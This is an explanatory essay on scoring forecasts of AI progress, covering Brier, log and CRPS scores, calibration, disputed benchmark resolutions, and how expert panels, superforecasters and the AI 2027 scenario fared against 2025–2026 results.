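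The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. Suppose a milestone arrives after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasters on milestones that most people thought unlikely. However, a single forecast of 0% for something that happens gives an infinite log score, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

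The log score is also directly linked to Bayes' rule. If the year passes without a success, the two log scores in the table differ by 1.08 nats, or a factor of 2.9 in probability. That factor raised the weight on Laplace's rule from 50% to 75% in the last section.

### Scoring a forecast of a number or a date

Many forecasts are about a quantity, such as next year's best benchmark score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) turns such a forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is z or lower, and x is the actual result, the score is

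∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ x)]² dz

where 1(z ≥ x) is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to benchmark scores of 10, 20 and 30 points, and the result is 30. Between 10 and 20, F is 1/3, which adds 10 · (1/3)² = 1.1. Between 20 and 30, F is 2/3, which adds 10 · (2/3)² = 4.4, for a total of 5.6 points. A forecast of exactly 20 would score 10, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the result. The spread-out forecast does better because it gave 30 a one-in-three chance, but it would have done worse (2.2 points against zero) if the result had been 20.

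### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone who gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated on them if two happen, and has a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who gave 90% to the two that happened and 10% to the other eight would score 0.01. Calibration therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

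Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten right.

For forecasts of numbers, the usual check is how often an 80% interval contains the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports this for an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025, some of them with 80% intervals. On five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, which looks like good calibration. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did.

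These percentages come from more than a hundred intervals per question, but all the intervals on a question share one outcome. If the best score on a benchmark had been ten points higher, many of its intervals would have missed together. For checking calibration, the survey is therefore closer to seven trials, one for each question with intervals, than to several hundred.

### Scoring a prior on later trials

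A prior for a success rate also forecasts the number of successes, so evaluators can score it on trials run after they set it. For ten attempts, the uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 10 the same probability, 0.091. Beta(1, 9), which has an invented base rate of 0.1 and κ = 10, gives a probability of 0.070 to three successes, the April result on The Last Ones, and 0.005 to six, the May result.

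The table shows the log scores. The last column is for a prior that gives equal weight to the other two.

| Result | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 9) | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/10 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 3/10 | 2.40 | 2.66 | 2.52 |
| 6/10 | 2.40 | 5.23 | 3.03 |
| 10/10 | 2.40 | 11.43 | 3.09 |

Beta(1, 9) could have outscored the uniform prior by at most 1.65 nats, if every attempt had failed. With six successes it scored 2.83 nats worse, and with ten it would have scored 9.03 nats worse. Even if Beta(1, 9) is right about the tasks in general, it gains only about 1.0 nat on average per ten-trial test, so one result like May's cancels the gain from nearly three tests.

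The mixture always gives a result at least half the probability that the uniform prior does, so its log score is never more than 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) worse. In return, it gives up about half a nat when every attempt fails.

An evaluator can use these scores to choose κ. For each past model, the evaluator sets the base rate from earlier models and calculates the log score of the new result under several values of κ, then keeps the value with the lowest total score across models. This is the maximum likelihood method from the section on the spread across tasks, except that each prediction uses only the information available at the time. The method needs results from many models. The April and May results together favour the uniform prior over Beta(1, 9) by a factor of 22, but nearly all of that comes from one result.

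### Milestones that nobody has reached yet

Scoring forecasts long before their deadlines creates a bias, because a milestone can be reached early but a miss can't be confirmed until the deadline has passed. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and AI systems reach three of them by the end of 2026. All three resolved questions came out "yes", so the forecaster looks much too cautious. If AI systems reach seven more by the end of 2030, the total will be 10 of 20, which matches the 50% forecast.

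The remedy is to score every milestone on the same date, including the ones still open, using the probability that the forecaster gave to success by that date. That requires a forecast for several dates. If F(t) is the probability of success by date t, an unreached milestone has a log score of

−ln(1 − F(t))

In the quarterly example from the last section, Laplace's rule gives a 71% chance of no success in the first two quarters and the trend gives 59%. If that happens, their scores are 0.34 and 0.52, so half a year without a success counts slightly against the trend. If the success then comes in the third quarter, the trend ends up 0.94 nats ahead, because it had given that quarter 23% and Laplace's rule had given it 9%.

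The wait so far provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for distant dates. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 3% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and puts most of the remaining probability after 2040, two years without a success changes the score by 0.03 nats.

### Why a score needs another forecast beside it

A forecaster's score depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. The only way to judge forecasters is therefore to compare them on the same questions.

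ForecastBench (Karger et al., 2025) makes such comparisons for AI systems, using only questions that have no known answer at the time of the forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, and GPT-4.5, the best language model in the sample, had 0.101. Someone who gave 72% to the correct answer every time would score about 0.081.

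That figure is not comparable with a score on AI milestones. If AI systems reach one of 20 milestones, a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance scores 0.048 without knowing anything about any of them. Even ForecastBench has to adjust its scores for difficulty, because superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and newer AI systems answer different ones. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment objects that this makes the comparison between superforecasters and newer systems partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

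Simple baselines are hard to beat. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tests AI forecasting methods on 400 ForecastBench questions against a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline uses the crowd's estimate if there is one, and otherwise a base rate from past data. Only the paper's own method beat it by a statistically significant margin.

Two baselines are useful for judging expert forecasts of an AI milestone because they tend to be wrong in opposite directions. An expert who beats neither has added nothing to a simple calculation. The first is a base-rate forecast, such as Laplace's rule or one of Davidson's priors with a chosen number of virtual successes, which doesn't account for progress. The second is a trend forecast, which assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace.

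Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose two forecasters' average Brier scores truly differ by 0.02, as in the ForecastBench comparison, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. They would need about 216 independent questions for the expected gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, and most sets of AI milestones have far fewer. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions in the spring 2026 round. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the next round, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). The contest found significant differences in 2025, when the gap was as large as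 20 points.

### ARC-AGI-3 and other disputed resolutions

Scoring a forecast also requires agreement about what happened. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 3 September 2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. The Foundation treats the Standard score as the one to compare with other models.

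Suppose someone had forecast a 10% chance that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.01 if the question were resolved with the Standard score and 0.81 if it were resolved with the other score. A forecaster who predicted a score of 60% would be off by 3 points in the first case and 40 in the second. More trials wouldn't settle which score to use, since both could be exactly right for their own set-ups. The question has to name the harness, just as the question about the first Erdős solution has to name the budget.

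Several such problems affected the AI Digest survey. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period. The OSWorld result also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. For FrontierMath, forecasters started from a score of about 25% that OpenAI had measured for its o3 model, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored only 18.7%. A question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

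A forecast question can become harder to score if the benchmark later changes, as with FrontierMath's corrected problem set, or if successes are miscounted. A forecaster should say in advance what happens if the benchmark changes, for example that the question resolves on the old version or not at all.

### An expert panel and fifteen programming problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), one of the largest continuing records of AI forecasts, collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is captured by a single median.

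In late 2025, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best accuracy AI systems would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

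A reader noted under the post that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If its true success rate were 14%, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 is 15% to 58%. Using the experts' 14% as a base rate with κ = 10 gives an estimate of 26%, which is still nearly twice their forecast but well below their figure for 2030.

The question also resolves on the best score by any model, so each model tested is another chance for a high score by luck. If five models each had a true rate of 14% and their results were independent, at least one would solve five or more problems 22% of the time. According to the same comment, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

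The question will still resolve to at least 33% under its rules, but these points make that result weaker evidence of the models' underlying ability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, though the two figures may refer to different models or problem sets. If 53% is right for the same test, it means eight problems out of 15, and a true rate of 14% becomes very implausible.

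### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts of the longest horizon by the end of the year.

| | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Best model when the survey opened, 20 April | 1.5 hours |
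| Public's median forecast for end-2026 | 3 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, added 8 May | 3.1 hours |

With almost eight months left, Mythos Preview had already passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two. The experts' median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Todd, a panel member, forecast 6 hours, which implies doubling about every four months.

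The starting figure of 1.5 hours was also out of date before the survey closed. METR had not yet added Mythos Preview to its chart, so anyone who extrapolated from the chart started from an older model. Their forecast could be wrong even if they had the right growth rate. A forecaster who expected seven-month doubling from 3.1 hours in early May would have predicted about 6.8 hours by the end of the year.

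Other LEAP questions will stay open much longer. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. LEAP's question about AGI resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so forecasters are partly predicting the panel's opinions. Experts gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

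### AI Futures grades its own scenario

LEAP's medians were too low on these questions, but AI 2027, a well-known forecast published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. It is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

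Progress on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with the faulty tests, was much slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the project first averaged within categories to stop that topic from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters themselves judged which of these counted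 as the forecast.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario that August and put the pace at 70% to 90%. They also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Removing the SWE-bench prediction would raise the average, while removing computing predictions that were mostly on pace would lower it. The change since February therefore reflects both real progress and a different set of predictions.

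METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. If 1.7 is right, that forecast has a log score of at least 3.2 nats.

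But 1.7 is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. Scoring the model as though the question had resolved would therefore treat an uncertain estimate as a known outcome.

All of the forecasters in the update moved their forecasts sharply, and they now expect an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction but thinks that many people should have updated months earlier. He also warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can produce large changes in dates.

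### Earlier benchmark forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and experts. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks or competitions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

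| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress was faster than both groups expected on all four, and superforecasters were further off each time. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that even the medians beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which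 suits simple rules.

No view of long-term risk was consistently associated with accuracy on these questions, so the records don't show whose forecasts of distant AI milestones deserve more trust.

Forecasters look better in the AI Digest's survey, where they predicted what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
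|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They were also much closer than a forecast of no change would have been, although that is a low bar in a fast year. (OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and it raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24%.)

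Most respondents had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group like that would probably do well in a year of rapid progress, so its good results don't show that forecasters in general were well calibrated. Even this group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

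### Errors that move together

How much more probability the experts gave to the results of the 2022 contest's four AI questions than the superforecasters did depends on whether the questions are treated as independent. If they are, the probabilities in the table can be multiplied, and the experts gave the four results together 65 times as much probability. But all four results depended on language models' general improvement, so anyone who underestimated it on one question would have underestimated it on all of them. If the four questions count as a single observation, the factor is only 2.8, the average advantage per question.

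Related questions overlap in the same way as repeated attempts at one task. By the same formula, ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 between any two are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to just under two, so adding more benchmark questions about the same year provides very little extra information.

If a forecaster is well calibrated, each result has an even chance of landing above the forecast median. With four independent questions, all four results would land above it 6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, this would happen 27% of the time under a beta-binomial distribution (κ = 1, mean one half). The direction of the errors alone is therefore weak evidence of bias in the 2022 contest. The low probabilities that superforecasters gave, 9.7% on average, are stronger evidence, but correlation between questions weakens this evidence too.

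A single wrong input can also cause errors across many forecasts. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year. According to the retrospective, the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. This error would make every date that depended on the estimate too late, however many milestones the forecast covered. Several smaller errors were in the same direction.

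Correlation is just as much of a problem when judging forecasters who did well. After one year of fast progress, everyone with short timelines looks skilful, though they would all have looked reckless if progress had been slow. To separate skill from a lucky general view, a contest needs several years of results and questions on which people who share that view disagree, such as which benchmarks will rise fastest.

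### Did forecasters anchor too strongly on the past?

According to Todd, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In terms of shrinkage, he gave the old and new growth rates about equal weight, when he should have given the old rate less.

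Part of the mistake may have come from thinking in percentage points. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. To someone thinking this way, a success rate near zero seems barely to move even while it doubles.

The FrontierMath forecasts in the AI Digest survey only partly fit this account. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was about 30% too low. Afterwards it was about 10% too high, so people who had just seen a large jump slightly overreacted to it. Epoch AI's author made the same mistake, thinking 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025. Giving recent results more weight would not have improved these later forecasts.

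Few questions have resolved and the records overlap, which is a reason to doubt any general lesson. LEAP's programming and time-horizon questions, Todd's list and much of the AI Futures grading all cover the same 18 months. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two were too low. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 26% chance of missing at least two of the five. Todd also made his comparison in October 2026, when forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but couldn't yet be confirmed as too high.

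Still, the 2022 contest and the LEAP questions came from different years, and in both, experts and superforecasters expected slower benchmark progress than occurred. The fast trend was also public knowledge by April 2026, so the median expert's seven-month doubling time is harder to excuse than a similar forecast from early 2025. This is reasonable evidence that broad panels gave older rates too much weight on benchmark questions. It doesn't extend to every kind of AI forecast, since AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. It also doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much faster the next forecast should be.

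A forecaster who can't tell which of two growth rates will continue can give each half the weight, with some spread around each, instead of choosing a rate in between. An 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and about 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. A narrow forecast around 4.9 hours would be wrong in both cases. The split forecast keeps a good share of its probability near the result whichever trend continues, and its log score is at most 0.69 nats worse than if the forecaster had picked the right trend.
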